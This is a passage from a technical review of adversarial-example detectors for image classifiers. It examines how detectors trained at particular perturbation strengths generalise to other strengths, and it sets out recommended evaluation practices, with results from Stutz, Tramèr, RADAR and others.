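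The proof does establish a more specific result, which is a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the noise distributions of any two attacks. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If no attack changes any pixel value by more than epsilon, the noise from each attack is within epsilon of zero noise in the l-infinity norm, so any two attacks are within 2 × epsilon of each other. This is correct, but an image with zero noise is a clean image, so the same argument also places every attack within epsilon of clean images.

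For example, FGSM noise at 2/255 is 2/255 away from zero noise and at least 6/255 away from FGSM noise at 8/255. Any ball around the weaker attack that is large enough to contain the stronger one therefore also contains clean images and images with harmless random noise of similar size. So being inside the ball can't be what makes an input detectable.

Wang and colleagues deduce from the theorem that the attack distributions have an "open covering", a family of open sets that together contain all of them, and propose to train on it. But every collection of distributions in a metric space has an open covering, since the whole space is one. For the detector's output to carry over to an unseen attack, the forged noise must come close enough to that attack. How close depends on how fast the detector's score can change, as with the Lipschitz bound in the previous section, and the theorem doesn't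 address that rate. Wang and colleagues call the method heuristic, and the support for it comes from its results.

### How the forged noise behaves across epsilon

The supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* includes a small train-by-test matrix. Its rows show the epsilon of the FGSM attack that supplied the noise, and its columns show the epsilon of the PGD attack in the test, both in steps of 1/255. These are the AUCs:

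| Dataset and training epsilon | Tested at 2 | Tested at 4 | Tested at 6 | Tested at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 0.955 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 and 4 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet100, 2 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet100, 4 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet100, 2 and 4 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

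Unlike the LID detector, this one lost almost no performance when trained on two strengths together. The supplement recommends training across a range because it restores performance at 2/255, but the detector trained at 2/255 alone did just as well there. The gain over training at 4/255 came from including weak noise, and mixing strengths added little.

The table also adds more recent evidence on the one-way pattern that Metzen and colleagues found in 2017. The pattern is in the same direction, but an AUC of 0.95 at half the training strength is a much milder failure than that of some older detectors. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave at least 95% accuracy on each attack and 98.6% on clean images. The sweep reports only AUC, so whether the same threshold works at 2/255 is unknown.

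The matrix doesn't include a detector trained at 2 and 4 and tested at 3, the one test that would measure interpolation. There is some reason to expect such a detector to succeed. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by epsilon, so the average squared change is about epsilon squared. The random shift to the mean adds α² to this on average. A shift of 3 would exceed the full range of an image whose values run from 0 to 1, so the shift is presumably measured in colour steps. On that assumption, noise forged from FGSM at 2/255 has a typical size, before masking, between 2 and √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 colour steps, a range that includes 3. For noise forged at 4/255, the typical size is between 4 and 5.

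Training at both 2/255 and 4/255 would therefore cover much of the range between them. The same calculation may also explain the asymmetry. The shifts make the noise larger on average and never smaller, so a detector trained at 4/255 would have been trained on little that resembled an attack at 2/255. The masks complicate this explanation because they remove the noise from some pixels. Wider gaps would be too wide for the shifts to cover. For example, training on noise generated at 2/255 and 8/255 would leave out strengths between about 3.6/255 and 8/255.

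### A label that changes with distance

Perturbation Forgery labels all forged noise as fully adversarial, whatever its size. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, let the label depend on the size of the change. They train the classifier itself rather than a separate detector. The system rejects an input if the classifier's confidence in its top class is too low, so training aims for high confidence on clean images and low confidence on attacked ones.

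An ordinary training label is one-hot, with all the probability on the true class. Total uncertainty corresponds to a uniform label, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. For a perturbation δ, Stutz and colleagues use a blend of the two:

label = λ · one-hot + (1 − λ) · uniform, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

The exponent ρ sets how quickly the label turns uniform. With their choice of ρ = 10 and ten classes, the target confidence in the true class is:

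| Size of the change, as a share of epsilon | 0 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target confidence | 100% | 64% | 41% | 15% | 10.1% | 10% |

The target distribution is already close to uniform at a quarter of the perturbation budget, epsilon, and stays close to uniform up to the full budget. Every strength up to epsilon has its own label, and the labels change smoothly, so the training objective defines a target for the strengths between any two others. When a detector is trained with the labels "clean" and "attacked" at 2/255 and 8/255, no target is defined for 5/255.

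The attack that generates the training images also helps, because it searches the whole budget for the change that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. If the classifier gave a wrong class high confidence at 3/255 but not at 8/255, the attack could produce an image at 3/255, and training would then correct the error. Single-step training at one fixed size lacks this safeguard, which is how the classifier in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiment became weak at intermediate sizes.

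Evaluation follows the same principle. Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They then ran seven attacks, with many restarts, and for each test image kept the worst result found anywhere within the budget. Their robust error is roughly the share of accepted images for which some attack produces a wrong answer that the system also accepts. These are the figures for standard adversarial training, using an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and for the confidence-calibrated version:

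| Dataset | Epsilon | Standard | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (trained) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | 0.03 (trained) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 (trained) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |

The error rate at the trained epsilon counts errors from perturbations of any size up to that epsilon, so the 7.4% on MNIST is an upper bound on the error rate at every smaller strength, at least against the attacks tested. A test at one held-out strength would cover far less of that range.

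The 68.4% ceiling on CIFAR-10 rules out very little. The failures could be concentrated at one strength or spread over all of them, and the results do not show which. Upward extrapolation also works on MNIST and partly on SVHN, but not on CIFAR-10. So the method removes the gap from the training objective, but the trained classifier meets that objective well only on the easier datasets.

The ceiling also depends on how thoroughly the attacks search. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error of 23.6%, while all the attacks and restarts combined produced 39.1%. Other detectors did worse under the same evaluation. The LID detector's robust error at the trained epsilon was 91% on SVHN and 99% on CIFAR-10. The attacks on LID were much more thorough than those in Lu and colleagues' experiment, though they were not designed specifically for LID.

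### Estimating the strength instead

A detector could also try to estimate how strong an attack is and raise an alarm whenever the estimate is clearly above zero. An attack of intermediate strength would then produce an intermediate estimate.

*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) tested whether a network can identify the attack algorithm and its epsilon. The 17 classes were four attacks at four epsilons each, plus an attack that pastes a patch onto the image. There was no class for clean images, so the experiment tested identification, not detection.

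A network given the exact perturbation identified the right class 99.4% of the time. A defender has only the attacked image, and a network trained on those images averaged about 55%. To get a rough "fingerprint" of the attack, Nicholson and Emanuele compressed each attacked image as a JPEG, which tends to remove small disturbances, and subtracted the result from the attacked image. Networks trained on these fingerprints reached 85.1%.

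A harder version of the task added l2 PGD attacks with epsilons of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the existing ones at 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Accuracy on the fingerprints fell to 72.1%, with mistakes on the l2 PGD attacks at all but the largest epsilons. Accuracy on the exact perturbations was still 97.2%, so the strengths could in principle be told apart, but the fingerprints had lost information needed to do so.

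The new values were more closely spaced, but two of the four were also smaller than any of the originals, and the networks had already struggled with small epsilons. Accuracy is also a harsh measure here, because mistaking 0.25 for 0.3 counts as much as mistaking it for 2.0, although a defender would hardly care about the first error. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest regression, in which the network outputs a number on a continuous scale, as a better way to estimate epsilon.

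*FAD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) classifies inputs, including clean images, by the intensity of their perturbation. This allows each input to be sent to a suitable defence, since many defences work only within a limited range of strengths. The method splits the image into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform, amplifies the fine detail, where attacks of different strengths differ most, and passes the rebuilt image to a 16-layer network. Its training attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

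Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.95% across different attacks and intensities in the l2 norm. This is far above the fingerprint results, perhaps partly because the attack strengths were further apart. The attacks they use to illustrate the method have epsilons of 1, 2 and 8, whereas Nicholson and Emanuele's network had to distinguish 0.2 from 0.25. In a plot of an ordinary classifier's internal features, the images attacked at 8 were almost entirely separate from the rest, while those attacked at 2 were only partly separate from clean images.

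A classifier that can only predict attack strengths of 0, 1, 2 or 8 cannot label an attack of strength 4 correctly. It still detects the attack if it predicts any strength other than 0. But its training doesn't rule out a prediction of 0, because it treats the four strengths as unrelated categories.

Regression at least puts the strengths in order, but it doesn't guarantee sensible outputs between them either. Suppose a network learns to output 0 for clean images, 2 for attacks at strength 2 and 8 for attacks at strength 8. The function t + 0.15·t(t − 2)(t − 8), where t is the attack strength, fits all three perfectly, but at strength 5 it gives −1.75, which is lower than the output for clean images. A smooth, simple fit would give something close to 5. Regression makes that result natural, but only training examples at strengths between 2 and 8 can enforce it.

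### The same problem with hidden messages

Researchers who look for messages hidden in images faced this problem earlier. Message length corresponds to attack strength, because a longer message usually requires more changes to the image, and the investigator rarely knows the length in advance. In *Detecting messages of unknown length*, Pevný (2011) showed that accuracy can fall significantly when the message lengths in training differ from those in use, and proposed two remedies.

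The first is to estimate the amount of hidden data, which corresponds to estimating epsilon. *From Blind to Quantitative Steganalysis* (2012) describes tools that estimate the number of changes made to an image, which for most hiding methods increases with the length of the message.

The second approach is to assume a probability for each possible message length. Without that assumption, the investigator is comparing one specific hypothesis, "no message", with a family of hypotheses, "a message of some length", and there may not be a single test that is best against every member of the family. Assigning probabilities to the lengths combines the family into one distribution, which does have a best test. That test is best on average over the assumed lengths, but may be poor at any one of them.

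Training a detector on an even mix of 2/255 and 8/255 amounts to assuming that half of attacks will have each strength and none will fall in between. A defender can cover the strengths in between by drawing a new epsilon at random for every training image. With 45,000 attacked images and epsilon drawn uniformly between 2/255 and 8/255, about 7,500 would fall between 4.5/255 and 5.5/255. FGSM takes no longer to run at one epsilon than at another, so this change adds almost no computing time.

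The distribution of training strengths still affects the result. In the bell-curve model, spreading the strengths evenly from 2 to 8 raises the threshold from 1.35 to about 1.84, because fewer of the training attacks are weak. False positives fall from 8.9% to 3.3% and detection at strength 4 barely changes, but detection at strength 2 drops from 74% to 56%. A defender who expects mostly weak attacks should draw more of the training strengths from the low end, though attackers may not use the strengths the defender expects.

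## What changes when the attacker chooses the strength?

Drawing training strengths at random prepares a detector for an attacker who also picks strengths at random, but a real attacker can try several and keep whichever works best. The defender's risk then depends on the detector's worst result over all strengths, which can be poor even when the average is good.

Suppose a developer trains a detector on PGD at 2/255 and 8/255, then tests it at seven strengths. These numbers are invented:

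| Epsilon | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 | 6/255 | 7/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the classifier | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 97% | 96% | 90% | 30% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Attack success | 1% | 2% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

An attack succeeds if the image fools the classifier and gets past the detector. The bottom row is the share of images that fool the classifier times the share that the detector misses, which assumes that the two are independent. Over the seven strengths, detection averages 86% and attack success averages 12%, but an attacker who always uses 5/255 succeeds on 63% of images.

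An attacker who can check the detector's verdicts may do better still by choosing a strength for each image, because some images that fail at 5/255 may succeed at 4/255 or 6/255. If no image succeeds at more than one strength, the attacker's overall success rate is the sum of the bottom row, 85%. If every image that succeeds at any strength also succeeds at 5/255, the rate stays at 63%.

The worst strength for a detector can lie at either end of the range instead of in the middle. For detectors that work only near or above their training strength, it is usually the smallest epsilon that still fools the classifier. It can also be at the top, where attacks overshoot into another class, as *FADER* (2020) found for detectors that reject suspicious inputs.

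### A definition that covers every strength

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and the detector as a single system f, which returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. For a clean image x with true class y, the system makes an error if at least one of these holds:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the system misclassifies or rejects the clean image.
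- f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some image x̂ within distance ε of x, so the system accepts an altered image and misclassifies it.

The robust risk at ε is the share of images on which the system makes an error. One harmful change within the budget is enough for an image to count as an error, even if the system rejects every other change. The condition on clean images prevents a system that rejects everything from getting a perfect score.

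Budgets are nested, so every image within 5/255 of x is also within 8/255 of it. The robust risk at 8/255, like the robust error that Stutz and colleagues report, is therefore an upper limit on the risk at every smaller strength, though the risk at 9/255 may be much higher. In the invented example, attacks made at exactly 8/255 succeed only 1% of the time, but the robust risk at 8/255 is at least 63% because it includes the successes at 5/255.

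A true guarantee at 8/255 also covers every smaller perturbation. The interpolation problem arises for detectors that developers train or test on samples at fixed strengths. An FGSM image at 8/255 is one point at the edge of the allowed region, and good results there are weak evidence of how a detector performs in the interior.

The guarantee limits harm but does not require any particular detection rate. A system can meet it while flagging almost no attacks at 1/255, as long as it classifies the attacked images correctly.

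### Detection at one distance, classification at half

Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector that is robust at ε can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2, has no higher risk and cannot reject inputs. The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and returns the label of x̂ if the detector accepts it. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

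This works for any clean image x on which the detector makes no error at ε. If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂, the search always finds an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, because x itself is one. Any other image it finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x, where every image the detector accepts gets the right label. By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

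The result also holds in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by accepting an input only if every image within ε/2 of it gets the same label. Suppose an attacker moved a clean image by ε and the detector accepted the moved image with a wrong label. The image halfway between the two would also get the wrong label, which is impossible because it is only ε/2 from the clean image and the classifier is robust at that distance. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

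The two results can be used to check claims about detectors. On CIFAR-10, a system with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data reached about 79% at that strength.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust risk ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate on clean images

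Most of the papers had tested fixed attacks, so he used their miss rates to approximate the worst case. Twelve of the 14 papers' results implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. For example, the LID detector's results on MNIST implied at least 99% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.1, where the best classifier had 72%. The noise test from Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, with at least 66% at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255.

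The main objection is computing time, because searching a region for an image that a neural network accepts is a hard optimisation problem that nobody can solve both exactly and efficiently. The theorem therefore allows for an efficient detector that is far more robust than any efficient classifier. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power, and that his construction needs no extra data, though he acknowledges that the question is unsettled. Failing the check therefore casts doubt on a detector's claimed robustness but does not disprove it.

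### What certified detectors can promise

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof for individual images, so its figures do not depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. Certified detectors achieve close to the robust accuracy that certified classifiers imply is possible. A certified classifier that Tramèr cites has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. An efficient certified detector, which Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021, has 37% at 8/255. At 16/255, the implied figure is 33% and the efficient detector has 32%.

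The proof covers 37% of images at every attack strength up to 8/255, so no individual strength needs testing. For the other 63%, the system either makes an error or hasn't been proven to avoid one.

Certified detection of this kind trains one network to either classify an attacked image correctly or assign it to an extra "abstain" class. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) notes that this improves certified robustness most at large perturbation sizes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) added several abstain classes. The network did not make full use of them at first, but a modified training method fixed this and gave better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

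*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports the most recent results, which are for l2 attacks. Its detectors reject inputs with small margins. On ordinary classifiers, its proof covers only some attacks because it relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant. Deliberately raising the estimate increased the share of attacks the proof covered on CIFAR-10 by up to 34.8 percentage points, but the detector then flagged more clean images and took longer to run.

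On ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 classifier, the method rejected every attack tested at an l2 budget of 0.1, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. A²D, an uncertified detector, caught 89.5% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 11.2%. But this budget is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading the change evenly over an image's 150,528 values moves each one by about a fifteenth of a colour step (1/255).

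An early method called CTT provides the opposite kind of certificate. It guarantees that any input it flags is adversarial, but it can miss attacks, so it guarantees no minimum detection rate at any attack strength.

### Training against an attacker who knows the detector

Several detectors that seemed to work against static attackers failed against adaptive ones. Some developers have responded by training their detectors on adaptive attacks, which they recompute as the detectors change.

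In 2017, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector against an attacker that tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the attacker gives to fooling the detector rather than the classifier. During training, they attacked each image with probability one half and drew σ at random each time, so training covered the whole range of trade-offs. They then tested the detector on CIFAR-10 at eleven values of σ, counting only attacked images that fooled the classifier. Its accuracy was above 70% at every value. A detector they trained only on static attacks was close to chance at σ = 0.3 and 0.4.

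The lowest point over σ is a kind of worst case, but they ran the whole test at an epsilon of 1/255, so it doesn't measure performance at other budgets. They also suggest that the inputs that fool such a detector may become irregular and hard for a gradient-based attack to find. If so, the 70% would partly reflect the attack's failure to find those inputs, and a better attack could lower it.

### Larger budgets should be harder

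Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) tested adaptive attacks at more than one budget in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. Their method, later known as generative adversarial training (GAT), trains a separate detector for each class. The aeroplane detector, for example, learns to accept clean images of aeroplanes and reject images of anything else. PGD first alters those other images, searching the whole budget for the change that makes them look most like aeroplanes to the detector. At test time, the classifier names a class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image.

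These are AUCs against attacks on the detector for one class in each dataset:

| Dataset and training epsilon | Smaller test epsilon | Larger test epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.9996 (at 0.3) | 0.9944 (at 0.5) |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 0.9997 (at 0.3) | 0.9983 (at 0.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.9866 (at 2/255) | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.9841 (at 2/255) | 0.9234 (at 8/255) |

With static attacks, detectors trained at a large epsilon usually do badly at smaller ones. Here, the CIFAR-10 detector trained at 8/255 did almost as well at 2/255 as the one trained at 2/255, and attacks at 8/255 were harder to detect than those at 2/255.

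A larger budget still allows every change that a smaller one did, so the best score an attacked image can reach never falls as the budget grows. The scores of clean images stay the same, so the AUC can only fall or stay level. Yin and colleagues didn't test any budgets between 2/255 and 8/255, but if PGD found the most effective change for each image, this detector's AUC at 4/255 can't be below 0.9234.

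That condition is demanding. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 detectors at 2/255 with PGD steps of different sizes:

| Training steps | AUC against 10 steps of 0.5/255 | AUC against 40 steps of 0.1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 0.9866 | 0.9892 |
| 10 steps of 1/255 | 0.9965 | 0.8848 |

The detector trained with large steps looked better until it was tested against an attack that used finer steps within the same budget. Yin and colleagues think large steps produce images that are essentially noise, which a detector can separate from natural images without learning anything useful about subtler attacks. Training with a budget of 2/255 therefore prepares a detector for weaker attacks only to the extent that the training attack explores those lower strengths.

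Yin and colleagues trained ten detectors at 8/255, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and their AUCs at that budget ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. The researchers chose which version of each detector to report by its performance on the test set. Tramèr's survey includes the 2020 version of this work, whose CIFAR-10 claims imply that a classifier could reach at least 90% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.85. The best known classifier had 66% at that budget.

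### When weaker attacks do better

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) report much stronger results for a method called RADAR. They left the classifier unchanged, trained a detector on static PGD attacks at 16/255, then trained it further on adaptive attacks at the same budget. Before the second stage, the average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 1.00 against PGD but about 0.13 against adaptive attacks. The second stage raised the AUC against adaptive attacks to 0.98. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, at most 6% of adaptive attacks at 16/255 succeeded against any of the 18 detectors they trained.

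In tests across a range of epsilon values, detection got worse as the attacks got weaker. The success rate of one adaptive attack, OPGD, reached 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with at most 5% at an epsilon of 16/255. On SVHN it was zero at every epsilon tested.

Any change that succeeds within a smaller budget is also available to an attacker with 16/255, so this sweep may be weaker evidence of resilience than Lapid and colleagues suggest. If an attack with a smaller budget succeeds on 17% of images, the true worst-case success rate at 16/255 is at least 17% for that detector, and the attack at 16/255 missed changes that would have worked. The same sign appears in their comparison with other detectors, where RADAR's robust accuracy against OPGD rises from 99.2% at 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255, even though worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget.

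Large attack steps in training may be part of the cause. RADAR trained with steps of 0.03, almost half of its budget of 16/255. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the detector that failed against finer attacks had also trained with steps of half the budget. Such training may cover faint changes poorly, even though they are within the budget. Lapid and colleagues did not test this with finer steps.

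Tramèr's bound also gives reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, the RADAR system with a ResNet-50 classifier had a clean error rate of 6.6%, a false positive rate of 5% and an attack success rate that rounds to zero. If no attack could do better, robust accuracy would be at least 88% at 16/255, and the bound would then imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. According to *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, the best adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench struggled to exceed 67% on CIFAR-10 in 2023.

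A more recent detector has much weaker results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a copy of the classifier to recover the true class of adaptively attacked images. The system rejects an input if this "verifier" assigns too little probability to the original classifier's answer. They trained and tested it at 8/255, half of RADAR's budget. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.79, and 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, at a false positive rate of about 5.6%. Results were nearly the same for two attack methods not used in training.

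Under Tramèr's bound, these figures imply a robust accuracy of roughly 30% or more at 8/255, which is easily plausible given existing classifiers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no other l-infinity budget, but they also ran a C&W attack with an l2 limit of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, 96% of the successful attacks got past the verifier. An l-infinity change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 size of at most 1.74, so the l2 budget contains the whole region that the verifier trained on and a good deal more that the training attacks had not explored.

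## How should a detector be tested at strengths it was not trained on?

A useful test changes only the attack strength. The tester trains a detector at two strengths, runs it on attacks at several strengths between and beyond them, and compares each result with that of a detector trained at the strength being tested.

The right attack strengths depend on the dataset. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that blindly following its checklist of common mistakes will probably be counterproductive. The example here uses training strengths of 2/255 and 8/255, which suit CIFAR-10. A range from 1/255 to 4/255 would make more sense on ImageNet, where Roth and colleagues found that 2/255 was enough to fool the classifier almost every time.

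### Change only the strength

PGD with an l-infinity budget, epsilon, is a reasonable default. The classifier, loss function and number of steps should stay the same at every epsilon, but the step size should grow with epsilon. Ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel value by only 5/255 from its starting point, which is too little for a budget of 16/255. Steps of 2/255 would overshoot a budget of 1/255 every time. A step size of epsilon/4 avoids both problems. The tester should also round pixel values in the attacked images to multiples of 1/255, because an 8-bit image file can't store anything finer.

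When varying attack strength in a test, it is easy to change something else by accident. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested five detectors and counted an image as detected only if the detector flagged every successful attack on it at a given epsilon. For most l-infinity strengths they used FGSM, BIM and PGD, but at 0.3125 they added C&W. They note that running more attacks at one epsilon makes it more likely that one gets through. A dip in detection at 0.3125 could therefore come from the extra attack.

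A detector trained at strengths of 2/255 and 8/255 can be tested between them at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7/255, below them at 1/255, and above them at 12/255 and 16/255. Values in an 8-bit image change in steps of 1/255, so the five intermediate strengths cover every l-infinity size between the trained ones. A single test at 4/255 could miss poor detection at 6/255.

The clean and attacked versions of a photograph should all go in the same set, training or test. The tester should also use only results at 2/255 and 8/255 to decide when to stop training. Choosing the version of the detector that does best at 4/255 would mean that 4/255 was no longer held out.

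### Compare with a detector trained at the test strength

Training a second detector on the test attack separates a failure to generalise from an attack that is hard for any detector, as a recent experiment on attack types shows. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector on models that measure how well an image matches a piece of text. They trained one detector on PGD and others on each of four further attacks. These are two of the AUCs against C&W:

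| Dataset and model | Trained on PGD | Trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 0.904 | 0.996 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 0.915 | 0.917 |

The detectors trained on PGD have nearly the same AUC in both rows. Training on PGD instead of C&W lowered AUC a lot on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Tiny-ImageNet, because C&W is harder to detect there even for a detector trained on it.

The same comparison works for strength, with epsilons in place of attack types:

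| Training strengths | Reason for training this detector |
|---|---|
| 2/255 and 8/255 | It is the detector under test |
| Each held-out strength alone | Shows how hard that strength is to detect |
| 2/255 alone | Shows whether the weaker attacks were enough |
| 8/255 alone | Shows whether the stronger attacks were enough |

The detector trained at 2/255 alone is a necessary comparison because detectors often transfer to stronger attacks. If it does as well at 4/255 as the detector trained at both 2/255 and 8/255, the success is extrapolation from 2/255, and training on the 8/255 attacks did not improve detection at 4/255.

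All these detectors should have the same design, number of training images and training time. *GraphRectify* is a good example. To judge a detector moved from one classifier to another, it trains a fresh detector on the new classifier with the same architecture, data, objective and number of epochs.

The score of a detector trained at the test strength isn't a strict upper limit, because training can fail on very faint attacks, as it did in one of Metzen and colleagues' experiments. If the detector under test scores much higher than this comparison detector, the comparison detector probably trained badly.

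### Set one threshold, on clean images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a useful detector from a useless one. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that flags 20% of attacks and no clean images has 60% accuracy, the same as one that flags every attack and 80% of clean images.

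The tester sets the threshold at the score that 1% of clean images exceed and uses it at every attack strength. Each detector needs its own threshold, since detectors may score on different scales, but the threshold must not change with epsilon, because a defender doesn't know the epsilon of an incoming attack. Granese and colleagues report the false positive rate at which a detector catches 95% of attacks. That measure implies a different threshold for each strength, so it can hide a case where a fixed threshold catches attacks at 8/255 but misses them at 4/255.

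The clean test images should include some that the classifier gets wrong, since a deployed detector will receive those too. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* sets its thresholds using only correctly classified images, and notes that its method may reject most misclassified ones. Its nominal 5% false positive rate therefore understates how often the system would reject clean images in use.

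A test should report AUC as well as the detection rate. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of their detector, one reduced version had an AUC of 0.947 and caught 74% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, while another had an AUC of 0.978 and caught 88% at the same rate. A high AUC with a low detection rate at a held-out strength suggests that the threshold is misplaced, as with the detector from Sterneck and colleagues.

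### Attacks that don't fool the classifier

Attacked images often leave the classifier's answer unchanged at low strengths, and researchers differ on whether to count these images. Metzen and colleagues count them. *AdvCheck* (2023) divides the number of detected examples by the number the classifier gets wrong, and Granese and colleagues likewise discard attacks that fail.

The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 correctly classified images at each of three strengths, with these invented results:

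| Epsilon | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the classifier | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 340 | 700 | 950 |
| Images that don't fool it | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 80 | 0 |
| Detection rate, all attacked images | 52% | 78% | 95% |
| Detection rate, successful attacks only | 85% | 87.5% | 95% |
| Attacks that fool the classifier and escape detection | 6% | 10% | 5% |

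The detector looks nearly useless at 2/255 when every image is counted, but fairly steady across the range when failed attacks are excluded. The share of attacks that do harm (bottom row) is highest at 4/255, although neither detection rate is lowest there. A report should give both detection rates and the share of attacks that do harm.

Dropping failed attacks also changes which photographs are in the test. At 2/255, only the images that are easiest to push into another class remain, while at 8/255 all of them remain. A change in the detection rate could then come from the different images rather than the change in strength. To check for this, the tester can measure the detection rate at every higher strength on the same 400 images that fool the classifier at 2/255.

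Granese and colleagues also found that some detectors scored better when they had to catch several attacks on each image than when they faced only one. This can happen because an image on which one attack fails drops out of that attack's results, but stays in the combined results if another attack succeeds, and may count there as a correct detection.

### Should a detector flag harmless changes?

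*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* argues that a system should accept a slightly altered image if it can still classify it correctly. If a car's sign reader rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, the car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to step in. Tramèr's definition of robust risk, like most earlier work on systems that can reject inputs, does not penalise rejecting an altered image, however small the change. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system could use tiny changes to trigger rejections, and the published results would not show the problem.

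The paper's solution is to make the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. In the simplest version, rejecting a change of size up to α·ε counts as an error, where α lies between 0 and 1, and rejecting a larger one does not. Accepting an altered image and misclassifying it is an error at any size up to ε. At α = 0, the only rejections that count as errors are those of clean images, as in Tramèr's definition. At α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, and the measure becomes the ordinary error of a classifier under attack. Plotting the error for every α lets users who would penalise rejections differently find the figure that applies to them.

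These are the error rates on MNIST for attacks of up to 0.4, for the confidence-calibrated system from Stutz and colleagues and for the paper's own method, CPR:

| Changes that the system must not reject | None (clean images only) | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated | 24.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| CPR | 9.6% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

The confidence-calibrated system rejects under 2% of clean images, but almost every test image can be changed by 0.02 or less, about five colour steps, so that the system rejects it. Its training encourages this because, with the settings Stutz and colleagues chose for MNIST, the target confidence for a change of 0.02 is only about 55%.

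CPR uses PGD to run the consistency check from Tramèr's proof, rejecting an input if it finds a nearby point that the classifier assigns to a different class. In the ideal case, the classifier is right on every clean image, each clean image is at least 6/255 from the nearest class boundary, and CPR rejects every input within 2/255 of a boundary. A change of less than 4/255 then leaves the image more than 2/255 from the boundary, so CPR accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. A change of up to 8/255 can cross the boundary by at most 2/255, so CPR rejects any image that crosses.

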